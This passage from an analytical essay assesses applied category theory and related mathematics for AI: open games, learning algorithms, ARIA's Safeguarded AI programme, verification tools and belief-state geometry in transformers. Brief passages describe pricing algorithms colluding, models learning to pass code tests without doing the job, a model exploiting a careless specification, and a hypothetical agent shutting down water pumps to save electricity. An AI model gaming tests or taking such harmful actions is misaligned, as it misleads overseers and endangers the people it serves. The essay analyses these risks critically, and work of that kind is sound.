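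Other projects follow a similar pattern. Manifold Finance, a cryptocurrency company, was considering a service that would let users reserve computation on Ethereum for a future block at today's price. It hired 20squares, a consultancy, to find out when people would want to buy and sell such reservations. Bacha, Genovese and Zahn (2023), in *Using Open Games to Model Real-Life Financial Services*, report that the service makes sense only if both sides dislike risk. The paper that proposed the mechanism already contained that result. The model added detailed figures that help a company set its fees, by showing how high they had to be depending on how strongly each side disliked risk.

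20squares also worked for the research organisation Flashbots, modelling the auctions in which specialised firms compete to assemble Ethereum's blocks. In the proposal for *Auction Simulations under PBS* (2022), 20squares asked whether a single firm might come to dominate and promised to compare alternative auction designs. The announcement of the finished work describes a model that can simulate several kinds of auction and check strategies in them, but gives no answer about dominance.

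Philipp Zahn, one of the inventors of open games, works at 20squares, so most of this use is by the framework's own authors. But their clients and funders were outsiders, including the Ethereum Foundation, which gave a grant for work on smart contract incentives, according to CyberCat Institute's *Open Game Engine*. The software firm Tweag was also interested. Karachalias and van der Silk (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Open Games*, connected the library to RLlib, a standard Python package for reinforcement learning, so that people could train agents on games written in Haskell.

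The finding most relevant to AI comes from a study of pricing algorithms. Economists worry that learning algorithms may jointly keep prices high without being told to. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) argue that earlier studies were flawed because they tested the algorithms only against the rivals they had trained with. Algorithms tend to overfit to those rivals, so collusion in training may not carry over to a real market. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that limiting the algorithms' available strategies can make collusion more robust, because it limits overfitting. A regulator who allowed only simple algorithms in order to prevent collusion could therefore make it more robust.

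This is an external result about AI systems, and the researchers obtained it with a learning framework built on the engine. But the idea of testing an algorithm against unfamiliar opponents comes from machine learning, and the games were repeated price competitions, which economists have studied for decades. The researchers could have run the same experiment with other software.

### Learners and players in one form

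Categorical cybernetics uses the same structure, the lens, to describe both open games and neural networks. Capucci and colleagues turn a lens into a parametrised lens by adding a third connection to its forward and backward ones. Through this connection, a controller supplies a parameter and receives feedback about it.

A very simple neural network layer multiplies its input by an adjustable number, $p$. If $p$ is 2 and the input is 3, the output is 6. Suppose the later layers calculate that the network's error would rise by 4 for each unit increase in this output. The error then rises by $4\times2=8$ per unit of input and by $4\times3=12$ per unit of $p$. The layer passes the 8 back to the layer before it and the 12 to the controller. The controller is gradient descent, which moves $p$ a little in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, $p$ falls from 2 to 1.88.

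In a game, the strategy takes the place of $p$ and the payoff takes the place of the error. The controller is a player, whom Capucci and colleagues describe by a selection relation, their version of what mathematicians call a selection function. This is a set

$$\varepsilon\subseteq X\times(X\to R),$$

where $(x,k)\in\varepsilon$ means that the player is content with choice $x$ when $k$ gives the outcome of every choice. A player who maximises payoff is content only with the best choice. A less demanding player might be content with any payoff of at least 2. When two players act independently, a pair of choices is acceptable if each player is content given what the other has chosen, which for two maximisers is a Nash equilibrium.

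Capucci (2022), in *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games*, takes the comparison further. In slightly simplified terms, it looks like this:

| | Gradient learner | Game player |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | The network's parameters | A strategy |
| Changes it considers | Tiny adjustments | Any other strategy |
| Feedback it receives | How the error would change | How the payoff would change |
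| Response | A small step downhill | The best available strategy |

Capucci uses this comparison to show that backpropagation, which sends corrections back through a network, follows the same pattern as backward induction, which solves a game by reasoning from its last move to its first.

Separating the controller from the decision also fixes a defect in the original open games, which treated every decision as a separate agent. Capucci and colleagues can turn mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma into mutual cooperation without changing the game, by replacing the two controllers with one that maximises the total payoff. As they acknowledge, classical game theory already separated players from decisions, so the fix is an advance only within open games.

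The same operation gives a more interesting result when applied to neural networks. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A diagram of this system contains two copies of the discriminator, one for fake images and one for real ones, which must have the same parameters. The operation that lets a single player make two decisions also ties these copies together, by sending the same parameters to both and adding up their feedback. Engineers were already training such networks this way, so the benefit is a common description rather than a new method.

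### From value iteration to Q-learning

Hedges and a colleague next looked at reinforcement learning. One of its basic methods is value iteration, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s to estimate how much reward an agent can expect from each state of the world. If $U(x,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $x$, $f(x,a)$ is the next state, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\beta$ is a discount factor, the method improves an estimate $V$ by replacing it with

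$$V'(x)=U(x,\pi(x))+\beta\,V(f(x,\pi(x))).$$

For example, a machine earns 1 a day and its owner counts each day's delay as a 10% loss, so $\beta$ is 0.9. Starting from an estimate of 0, the method gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching the true value of 10.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, show that each improvement to the value estimate amounts to attaching one more optic, a generalised lens that can also handle chance. The forward part takes today's state to tomorrow's, and the backward part takes tomorrow's value, $r$, and returns $1+0.9r$. Connecting three copies gives an estimate that covers the next three days.

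In 2019 Hedges had used the open game engine to reproduce an existing model of countries deciding whether to cut emissions, and the results matched those of the original program, though Hedges recalls that the first version "almost melted my CPU". The engine already calculated how payoffs flow backward through a game, which is most of what value iteration requires. The theory later explained why this approach worked and how to do it properly. An engineer replaces the engine's yes-or-no answer with a payoff and attaches an optimiser that adjusts the strategy to increase it. Anyone who has already built a model to check equilibria can then also use it to train agents.

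It did not provide a new proof that the method converges. The usual proof applies Banach's theorem, since each step shrinks the error by a fixed proportion (10% in the example). Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto wanted to derive this from the structure of optics, but did not know whether the notion of distance used in the proof can be defined for optics. They also found that Q-learning, a method for agents that don't know how their environment works, made no essential use of optics.

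*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) filled that gap. It treats the learner's internal model as a lens, whose forward part turns the current estimates into a policy and whose backward part turns the latest experience into a correction to those estimates.

Their diagrams show how Q-learning differs from a similar method, SARSA. Suppose a learner gets a reward of 1 and arrives in a state with two options, which it values at 10 and 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning uses the value of the better option and moves the learner's estimate towards $1+0.9\times10=10$. SARSA uses the value of the option the learner actually takes next, so if the learner is exploring and takes the worse one, the estimate moves towards $1+0.9\times4=4.6$. The same policy appears twice in the SARSA diagram, whereas in the Q-learning diagram the learner acts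 on one policy and uses another to calculate its estimate.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto fit several other families of algorithms into this form, including ones that use neural networks, and take this as strong evidence that the approach is natural. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a form with a forward pass, a backward pass and a controller is so general that most methods of learning from feedback should fit it. It would be more impressive if the form had led them to an algorithm that nobody had tried. They also explicitly set convergence aside, although Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan had proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges under suitable conditions.

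Hedges seems to accept this division of labour. In *The Untapped Potential of Game Theory in Revenue Management* (2025), CyberCat Institute describes a pilot project with a major airline on setting fares that respond to competitors. The post explains that most pricing software forecasts demand but rarely models competitors explicitly. A compositional model suits the problem because airlines build journeys out of connecting flights.

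If the model keeps one airline's pricing policy fixed, the other airline can learn the best response with strong convergence guarantees, but these come from ordinary dynamic programming. If both airlines learn at once, there are few guarantees, though Hedges says the method usually works very well in practice. Compositional game theory doesn't make this problem any easier or harder. Hedges expected the approach to outperform traditional models for connecting flights, but the post gives no figures. Hedges presents the work as an example of how applied category theory should go, where category theory "makes its one contribution" by bringing compositionality to a new subject and other fields do the rest.

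### What a developer could do with the safety posts

CyberCat Institute says it wants to help people govern systems that can learn and decide, by working on both the theory and the software this requires. Only three posts on its blog are labelled "AI safety". In one of them, Jade describes an unfinished method for keeping a machine in its safe states when its neighbours can push it out of them.

Another, *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity*, is about AI systems that make economic decisions in markets and supply chains. CyberCat Institute worries that such systems may undermine the assumption that each participant is a separate individual. This is reasonable, since two companies that both let copies of one model set their prices are not independent in the usual sense. Capucci and colleagues' distinction between decisions and controllers would represent this well. But the post proposes research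 into the problem, so a developer can't yet use it to test a system.

*Learning with Invariant Preferences* comes closest to a design. It proposes building an AI whose architecture makes it seek or avoid certain states of the world whatever it learns. The post leaves the choice of those states to others and focuses on connecting them to a neural network. A developer would still have to solve a large part of the alignment problem, namely describing a state such as "nobody gets hurt" in terms of whatever the network has learned to represent, and keeping that description accurate as the network learns more.

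A developer would probably get more from the engine itself. For instance, before letting an AI agent bid in an auction, a company could model the auction and check whether the rules reward manipulation. The company would have to list the possible moves and payoffs, which is feasible for bids but not for everything a language model might write in an email.

### Categorical deep learning

Bruno Gavranović, Paul Lessard and four colleagues made the boldest claim for this kind of mathematics in *Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (2024). An architecture is the overall plan of a neural network, including which parts connect and which share parameters. Gavranović and colleagues wanted a single theory covering both the rules a network should obey and how to build a network that obeys them.

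For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number followed by a shorter list. A function can therefore process any list if we define its result for the empty list and a rule for combining the first number with the result for the rest. Starting with 0 and adding each number gives the sum. If the rule is instead a small neural network, the result is a recurrent neural network, which applies the same parameters at every position. Applying the same method to trees gives a network that can process the grammatical structure of a sentence. Symmetries lead to architectures in a similar way. If a network should recognise a cat anywhere in a picture, it should apply the same parameters everywhere, as convolutional networks do.

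Engineers had been using all three kinds of network for decades. The theory gives a single explanation of why their parameters repeat, which might help someone design a network for an unfamiliar kind of data. *Generalized Transformers from Applicative Functors*, a post on the CyberCat Institute's blog, attempts this by extending the transformer to data other than sequences. Such a design would be a usable result if someone trained it and it beat an ordinary transformer at some task.

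The claim about "all architectures" is harder to believe, because deriving several known architectures doesn't show that the theory covers the rest. Even if the theory did cover them all, that wouldn't help an engineer choose which one to build, since good and useless designs would fit it equally well.

Some working software exists in this area. In the comments on Baez's *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), St Clere Smithe mentions catgrad, a program by Paul Wilson that uses lenses to calculate the corrections for training a network. Wilson was using it at a start-up called Hellas. Engineers already have several mature programs for the same calculation, so catgrad would have to be faster, simpler or more reliable for them to adopt it.

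The largest commercial investment in categorical deep learning was at Symbolica, a company that George Morgan founded after leaving Tesla. Baez tells the story as a warning to other category theorists. Morgan doubted that existing deep learning methods could solve every problem, and began with an approach based on hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. The investor Vinod Khosla provided $2 million. The company then moved towards category theory because of Gavranović and Lessard's paper. Khosla liked the new direction and invested another $30 million, and Morgan hired several category theorists, including Neil Ghani, one of the inventors of open games.

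But Morgan was never fully convinced and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, he fired some of the category theorists, and another resigned. Non-disclosure agreements prevent them from discussing what happened. Neither the investment nor the firings are evidence about whether the idea leads to better networks. Symbolica has since released Agentica, a toolkit for building agents on top of existing language models. It doesn't test the theory, because engineers designed those models' architectures without using it.

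## Has compositional systems theory made systems easier to verify?

Compositional systems theory has been tested more publicly and on a much larger scale than categorical deep learning. ARIA, the British research agency, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, whose theory rests largely on DOTS. The money has paid for theorems, a proof assistant and a modelling tool, but it hasn't yet led to a clear example of a system that engineers can verify with DOTS and couldn't verify before.

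### What DOTS describes

Engineers who work on circuits, epidemics and software mean different things by "system", and in the view of Libkind and Myers "they shouldn't have to" agree. Anyone who wants to use DOTS specifies four things for their own field. For a heated room with a thermostat, these might be:

- Interfaces list what passes between a part and its surroundings. The room takes in heat and shows a temperature. The thermostat takes in a temperature and gives out "on" or "off".
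- Interactions connect interfaces. Here the room's temperature goes to the thermostat, and the thermostat's setting controls the heat.
- Systems fit the interfaces. The room could be a differential equation and the thermostat a two-line program.
- Maps compare systems. One model of the room might track temperature and humidity, and a simpler one only temperature. If humidity doesn't affect the temperature, forgetting it turns every step of the detailed model into a step of the simpler one.

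The most useful rule is that a map between two systems with the same interface still works after each is wired to the same component. Suppose an engineer swaps the detailed room for the simpler one and keeps the same thermostat. The two rooms look the same through the interface, so the map between them extends to the rooms with the thermostat attached. If the simpler combination never goes above 25 degrees, neither does the detailed one. The engineer can therefore verify the small model and rely on the result for the large one.

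Libkind and Myers use maps to describe many other things, including how a system behaves over time. A history of the room is a map to the room from a clock, which is a system that only counts. The map assigns a state of the room to every tick. A steady state of the room is a map to it from a system that never changes.

Earlier categorical frameworks had some of these features. In one tradition, wiring diagrams acted on systems, but maps could compare only systems with identical interfaces. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis allowed maps between systems with different interfaces, but his approach required every interface to have an input side and an output side. That doesn't suit two joined water pipes, which share a pressure that neither pipe sends to the other. DOTS can describe the pipes, machines that pass signals, and diagrams that are glued together.

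A participant in ARIA's programme, commenting on *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, called the work "next-gen control theory" and said that a lot of it combines existing work, including the results of Courser and Baez. Combining existing work is fine if it helps someone, but almost all the theorems in Libkind and Myers's paper show that the definitions give a consistent theory for each kind of system. An engineer will care more about whether a guarantee about the components still holds once they are connected.

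### Certifying two parts that affect each other

Under the assume-guarantee rule described earlier, each of a machine's states is either safe or unsafe. Engineers often want to know whether a system will settle down after a disturbance, which is less clear-cut.

Suppose $x$ and $y$ measure how far the voltages at two neighbouring power stations are from their targets. Each station corrects its own error but picks up some of the other's:

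$$x'=-2x+0.5y,\qquad y'=-3y+x,$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the rates of change per second.

An engineer can certify the first station without knowing how the second one works. A convenient measure of its error is $x^2$, which is zero only when the voltage is on target. Since $xy$ is never more than half of $x^2+y^2$,

$$(x^2)'=2x\,x'=-4x^2+xy\ \le\ -3.5x^2+0.5y^2.$$

So the first station's error shrinks, on the assumption that its neighbour's error is not too large. The same steps for the second station give

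$$(y^2)'=-6y^2+2xy\ \le\ -5y^2+x^2.$$

Neither bound by itself shows that anything settles, because each allows one error to grow while the other is large. But their sum is

$$(x^2+y^2)'\ \le\ -2.5x^2-4.5y^2,$$

which is negative unless both errors are zero. The total therefore keeps falling, and after one second at most 8% of it remains. A function like $x^2+y^2$ is called a Lyapunov function, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published the method in 1892. It shows that a system is stable without anyone having to solve its equations.

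Two equations this simple are easy to solve directly. The method is more useful for a grid with hundreds of stations, where each team can certify its own station. If one team replaces its equipment, it recalculates one bound, and someone rechecks the sum.

The check fails, as it should, when the combined system is unstable. If each station picks up three times the other's error, the equations become $x'=-2x+3y$ and $y'=-3y+3x$, though each station is still stable on its own. When both errors are 1, the first initially grows at a rate of 1 while the second stays where it is, and then both grow without limit.

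### What the new theorem adds

Engineers have had a test for such loops since 1966, when George Zames published the small-gain theorem. It guarantees that a disturbance dies out if it shrinks each time it goes round the loop. In the original equations, $x$ settles at 1/4 if $y$ stays at 1, and $y$ settles at 1/3 if $x$ stays at 1, so a disturbance returns at 1/12 of its size. With the stronger connection, the two factors are 3/2 and 1, so the disturbance returns 1.5 times as large. The two booksellers' pricing programs violated the same condition. In 1994 Zhong-Ping Jiang, Andrew Teel and Laurent Praly extended the theorem to nonlinear systems, in which the factor can depend on the size of the disturbance.

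Capucci and Myers work with the same broad class of systems. In these, the effect of the starting point fades with time, and a bounded input causes only a bounded departure from rest. Their method is a kind of bookkeeping. Each part has to show that its error measure falls at a rate at least equal to its own current value, apart from whatever its neighbours add. For the power stations, this gives

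$$(x^2)'\le -x^2+\tfrac{1}{12}y^2,\qquad (y^2)'\le -y^2+\tfrac{1}{5}x^2.$$

The neighbours' contributions add up to at most a fifth of $x^2+y^2$, the guaranteed rate of fall. At least four fifths of that rate remains, so the pair is stable. Capucci and Myers call the amount that the connection uses up the "slack". They prove that when engineers connect systems in several stages, they can add up the slack from each stage, and the whole is stable if the total is less than the guaranteed rate of fall.

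For the two power stations, the new theorem and the older small-gain test give the same answer, but the small-gain test is easier to use in one respect. Suppose the first station picks up ten times the second's error, while the second picks up a tenth of the first's. A disturbance comes back at a sixth of its size, so the small-gain test immediately shows that the pair is stable. But an engineer who adds up error measures can't use the simple sum $x^2+y^2$, because it is rising when both errors are 1. The engineer has to find a combination that always falls, such as $x^2+100y^2$. The theorem of Capucci and Myers works with this combination but gives no method for finding it.

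The contribution is the generality of the rules, which cover any wiring diagram. The same reasoning works for simple automata, decision processes with chance and hidden states, and differential equations. Certificates also transfer between models related by a map. If an engineer has certified a simple model of a room, the certificate carries over to the detailed model, even though the map from the detailed model to the simple one discards information.

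The paper's only worked example of stability puts two systems in sequence and recovers a result that the control theorist Eduardo Sontag had already established. This shows that a known method fits into DOTS, but not that DOTS can certify systems that could not be certified before. Stability needed separate treatment because ordinary lenses cannot record slack.

The hard part is usually finding the Lyapunov function. Once somebody suggests $x^2+100y^2$, checking it takes a few lines of algebra. ARIA hopes to automate the search by training neural networks to act as Lyapunov functions for systems too complicated for a person to handle, with a small, trusted program checking the result. Composition could help, since finding certificates for ten small parts should be easier than finding one for a large system. Researchers would need to show that this still holds when the parts affect one another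 strongly, as they do in a real grid.

### ARIA's £59 million test

ARIA started its programme in mid-2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, a more ambitious aim than verifying power stations. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

Dei Vilkinsons, whose software company HASH works on the programme, gives an example of such guarantees in ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), a collection of the programme's working papers. A shipment of vaccines is late and getting warm. An AI can let it continue, pause it in cold storage, reroute it or send replacement stock. It may weigh cost against delay, but it must never deliver a batch that has failed its quality checks. A verifier has to show, from a mathematical model of the supply chain, that the AI has only a very small probability of breaking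 this rule.

ARIA funded 22 theory projects to write such models. The projects, including one by Kosoy, covered category theory, probability, programming languages and the verification of neural networks. Myers was supposed to integrate the resulting formalisms, which Baez, an outside observer, thought "would be a huge job".

The plan changed in November 2025. Baez reported on Azimuth that 60 people had gathered in Edinburgh for a week-long meeting, but that the programme had separated all but a few of the teams from the main project and let them do what they liked. Three parts remained: software for programming with categorical concepts, DOTS itself, and some example applications. Baez warned that his account might contain errors. In August 2026 ARIA still listed 15 of the theory projects as active and seven, including Kosoy's, as closed. This is consistent with his account, since a team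 can keep its grant without contributing to the main project, and a project may close simply because its contract has ended.

A week after Baez's post, Dalrymple explained another change to the programme in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools. But every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and ordinary AI development seemed likely to supply most of the necessary abilities. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that the programme would probably choose nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once, the chief executive agreed, and the £18 million went to the tools instead.

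In its May 2026 programme thesis, ARIA says that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely to come in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Between June and August, ARIA also changed the heading under which it lists the programme from "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

None of this shows that DOTS failed. ARIA put more money into tools and kept DOTS when it dropped other formalisms from the main project. MATS's *Sophie Libkind*, a profile page from a research training programme, describes Libkind and Myers as joint leaders of the DOTS-based theory work. But the pivot makes the test less informative, because DOTS should be most useful for systems that mix software, physics and chance, such as an electricity grid. The programme's earliest evidence will now come from cybersecurity,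 where much of the work concerns pure software and engineers already have good methods of proof.

### What the programme has released

The main theoretical product was to be the 300-page account of the framework, due by September 2026. It isn't clear whether it was finished on time. In August, ARIA's website still described a "dissertation-length definition" of the programme's languages as the intended output, and no published copy is easy to find. Research on the framework was continuing, however. In late August, Nachmany (2026) gave a seminar at Topos Institute, *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, on combining DOTS with hyperdoctrines, a categorical treatment of logic.

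Topos Institute has also produced CatColab, software that lets people build formal models together in a web browser. ARIA's thesis lists it as further reading, not among the programme's results, so it is weak evidence of what the £59 million has bought.

Alifib is more clearly a product of the programme. Amar Hadzihasanovic, a mathematician in Tallinn, leads its development and describes it in the ARIA SgAI Notebook as an experimental programming language and proof assistant in which every program is a diagram. For example, a user can define two letters, $a$ and $b$, and a rule that turns $ab$ into $ba$. Applying the rule three times to $abab$ gives $bbaa$. Alifib stores those three steps as another diagram, which the user can inspect, replay or use as data in another program. It can similarly calculate $57\times(12+30)$ and return the whole calculation along with the answer, 2,394.

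alifib is meant to check what a program did on a particular run, as well as what its code should do. AI agents can already use it to propose steps in a proof, and a small trusted program accepts or rejects each one. It now works in a browser, but the examples are small. Its mathematics comes from the theory of higher-dimensional rewriting, which developed independently of DOTS.

Petrinaut, HASH's tool for drawing and running Petri nets, is closest to practical use. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens and events that move them. ARIA SgAI Notebook models a customer's nitrogen tank, with one token for each unit of gas. The supplier sends more after the customer has drawn 8 units, but the count ignores gas that boils off. If 12 units are left, and the customer draws 7 and the other 5 evaporate, the tank is empty but the count is stuck at 7, so the supplier never sends more. A computer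 can find this fault by listing every state that the net can reach. The fault can't occur if the supplier instead sends more whenever the tank falls to 15 units.

More elaborate nets describe the real situation better because their tokens can carry data, such as a tanker's cargo, and their events can take a random length of time. In one version of the model, two customers share a tanker. When the busier customer's tank falls to the level that triggers a new order, it has about 17 hours of gas left, but the tanker may need 19 hours to finish its other delivery, return to base and make the trip. A supplier can simulate this to find out how often the gas will run out.

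But the guarantees weaken as the model becomes more realistic. When the gas level can be any number, not just a whole number up to 54, there are infinitely many states and the computer can't list them all. HASH calls extending formal guarantees to such models an open research problem. Simulation can still estimate the probability of a failure, and some methods do this efficiently even when the probability is very small, but these estimates are not the proof of safety that the programme set out to provide.

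So far, DOTS has contributed little to these nets either. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed them at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of aircraft collisions. The search that finds the fault in the nitrogen model is a standard technique for Petri nets. Category theorists hope to contribute. The Manifund funding request *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI* proposes a categorical theory of how to control these nets and check their probabilities, which would directly address the open problem.

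HASH, which also leads the programme's work for ARIA on how people and AI write models together, reported in May 2026 that it was developing and testing applications with chemical and biopharmaceutical companies. If one of these companies let an AI make decisions because of a guarantee from these tools, that would be a usable result, but it would still be unclear whether DOTS had made the guarantee possible or HASH had used older methods.

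### Verified software without category theory

The programme's favourite precedent for verified software is seL4, the core of an operating system, which was verified without category theory. In 2009 a team in Sydney led by Gerwin Klein published a proof that seL4 does exactly what its specification allows, with every step checked by computer. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

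DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then tested such software in drones and helicopters. Its HACMS programme, which Kathleen Fisher founded, installed verified components, including seL4, and had professional hackers attack the vehicles. According to ARIA, which later chose Fisher as its chief executive, the verified components withstood sustained attack, even on a helicopter with people on board.

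This was compositional reasoning in practice. seL4 keeps programs apart, so a fault in the software that runs a camera can't spread to the software that flies the aircraft. To rule that out, engineers only have to verify the kernel and the few channels it leaves open, not the camera software. Klein's team also proved that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. In DOTS, a comparison like this between two descriptions of one system is a map. Libkind and Myers have given a general account of something seL4's developers were already doing with ordinary logic.

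The weakness of seL4's method is the amount of labor it takes. Verifying 8,700 lines took twenty person-years, or about one person-year for every 435 lines. At that rate, a program of a million lines would need some 2,300 person-years, even if the work grew no faster than the code. ARIA expects AI to reduce the labor. It probably will, but AI that writes proofs can also write them in the proof assistant that Klein's team used, so a drop in labor will not be evidence for DOTS.

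seL4's proof covers the software but not wind, fuel or a failing rotor. To show that a helicopter will stay in the air, engineers have to combine a proof about its software with equations for its flight and probabilities for its breakdowns. They now do this with separate tools and a good deal of judgement about how the results fit together. DOTS could make that step exact by providing a shared mathematics of interfaces and maps.

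A team could test this before anyone has verified a complete helicopter, by verifying a modest system that combines software with physical components, replacing one part, and measuring how much of the proof it had to redo. If teams using DOTS consistently had to redo much less than teams using existing tools, that would be good evidence that the theory had made verification easier.

### Is a verified firewall an alignment result?

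In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple named a verified firewall as the most likely demonstration of the programme's tools. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over their own wires, but many now rely on the internet, where AI is making capable attackers more common. A firewall with proven security properties would protect these connections. ARIA is now inviting teams to build such security software in eight-week cycles. It wants components that organisations can use in practice, with computer-checked proofs of their main security properties and a clear statement of the attacks they are meant to withstand.

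This would be a usable result, and it would make the world safer from some uses of AI. But it wouldn't be an alignment result, because a firewall has no effect on what an AI system tries to do. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent control its pumps, and the agent shuts them down to save electricity. The firewall would correctly let the agent's commands through because they carry the right credentials. The original gatekeeper would have been closer to alignment, because it would have required a proof that the agent's decisions kept the water running.

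A better argument that the tools could help with alignment is that training with them would give models fewer chances to be rewarded for cheating. AI developers train models to write software by rewarding code that passes tests, and models sometimes learn to pass the tests without doing the job. Dalrymple points out that a proof is harder to fake because it has to cover every case, not just the ones in the tests. ARIA plans to release its tools openly so that AI companies can train models on problems that require proofs.

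It could still exploit a careless specification. Suppose the specification for a firewall requires every message that gets through to carry a valid signature. A firewall that blocks all messages satisfies it, and the proof is very short. Someone has to add that genuine messages must arrive, and then think of whatever else is missing. ARIA expects that as proofs become easier, people will have to direct most of their attention to specifications and assumptions, and part of its programme is about helping them do so. That work contributes to the problem of telling an AI system what one wants, though it depends more on good tools for reviewing specifications than on category theory.

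The programme also needs AI agents that are already partly aligned. ARIA plans for agents to do most of the modelling and proving without anyone having to trust them blindly, but it acknowledges in its thesis that the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable they are. It therefore treats it as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

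## Has abstract theory predicted what is found inside trained networks?

Engineers design the systems that DOTS describes, whereas training produces the inner workings of a language model. Developers choose an architecture and an objective, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a trained network can check a theory about what those numbers represent. Computational mechanics, singular learning theory and the natural abstractions programme have all produced claims of this kind. Their mathematics is about as remote from everyday engineering as that of infra-Bayesianism, so they are a good test of whether abstraction itself keeps a theory from being useful.

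### What a predictor has to remember

Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, one for each step of this cycle. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which state the machine is in. Their belief state is the set of probabilities they assign to the three states, each of which starts at one third.

A reader who sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. One who sees 1 and then 0 can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the fixed one. For both readers, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the first knows that the digit after it will be 0, while the second gives a 0 there only a one-in-four chance. A predictor that stored only the odds for the next digit couldn't tell these two situations apart, so it would make avoidable mistakes in predicting later digits.

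In general, if $\eta$ lists the probabilities of the hidden states and $T^{(x)}$ holds the chances of moving from each state to each other state while printing $x$, the belief after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where dividing by the bottom line makes the new probabilities add up to one. Computational mechanics implies that an optimal predictor has to keep these beliefs apart whenever they lead to different futures. Researchers therefore expected a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) to represent the beliefs internally, in an arrangement that they could calculate beforehand if they knew the hidden process.

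Adam Shai and four collaborators tested this in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. It has a 90% chance of staying in the same state at each step, and each state has a different most likely token, which it produces 85% of the time. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The beliefs that someone reading the tokens can reach form a fractal inside the triangle, although the training data looks like a string of letters with no structure.

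They trained a small transformer on the letters, recorded its 64-dimensional internal activity for every possible input, and used linear regression to look for a plane in that activity that matched the triangle. They found the fractal, which emerged gradually during training and was still visible when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing of inputs and beliefs, every point collapsed to the centre.

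This was a real prediction, because the process alone fixes the shape of the fractal. But a simpler theory would also have done fairly well. In Mess3 the probabilities of the next token trace the same fractal at about two thirds of the size, and the network has to compute those anyway. (It outputs their logarithms, so an undistorted fractal is still a little surprising.)

A second process separates the two explanations. It generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ, which gives 36 belief states, many with the same odds for the next token. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances inside the network, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31%. In this case the researchers found the geometry only by combining the activity of all the layers. In a later review of the original online post on *Transformers represent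 belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai regretted leaving this experiment out. By then Simplex, the research organisation that grew out of the work, had a team testing the distinction more precisely.

The underlying idea is old. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which looks for belief states in a model trained on poker, takes it from the standard theory of decisions under partial information. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which applies the idea by training a network to predict its own next internal state, cites work from 1965. Computational mechanics contributed the detailed geometry and a reason to look for it, but did not imply that the geometry would be linear. One researcher built by hand a transformer that solves the three-bit problem perfectly without a linear layout, so the linear layout that training produces is an empirical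 finding about networks.

### Later tests in small networks

The theory first fell short in explaining activity inside the transformer. Belief updating happens step by step, while attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, handles them all at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found a different fractal just after the attention step, one the original theory had not predicted. The researchers then worked out how beliefs would update if each earlier token could only add its own separate correction, and this reproduced the second fractal.

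That explanation came after the observation, but it also gave figures for other quantities, such as how fast attention fades. In one version of Mess3, the hidden state has a 15% chance of moving to each of the other two states at every step. What a token reveals about the state is then multiplied by $1-3\times0.15=0.55$ at each step, so attention to that token should fade at the same rate, to about a twentieth after five steps. The trained network's attention followed this curve closely.

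In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran a sharper test between two hypotheses. They ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs at each step into one of 432 possible tokens, which was all the network saw. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, so a network would need $3^5-1=242$ dimensions to track all combinations jointly, but only $5\times2=10$ to track each process separately. Neither number could be adjusted to fit the results. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, whereas joint tracking would have needed 135.

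However, a simpler argument gives nearly the same number without belief states. When the five processes are independent, the probability of a token is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Three of the processes have three possible outputs and two have four, so the last layer needs at most $3\times2+2\times3=12$ dimensions to produce the right probabilities. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that in their processes a belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other. The experiment rules out the joint representation, but it doesn't distinguish the theory from this simpler argument.

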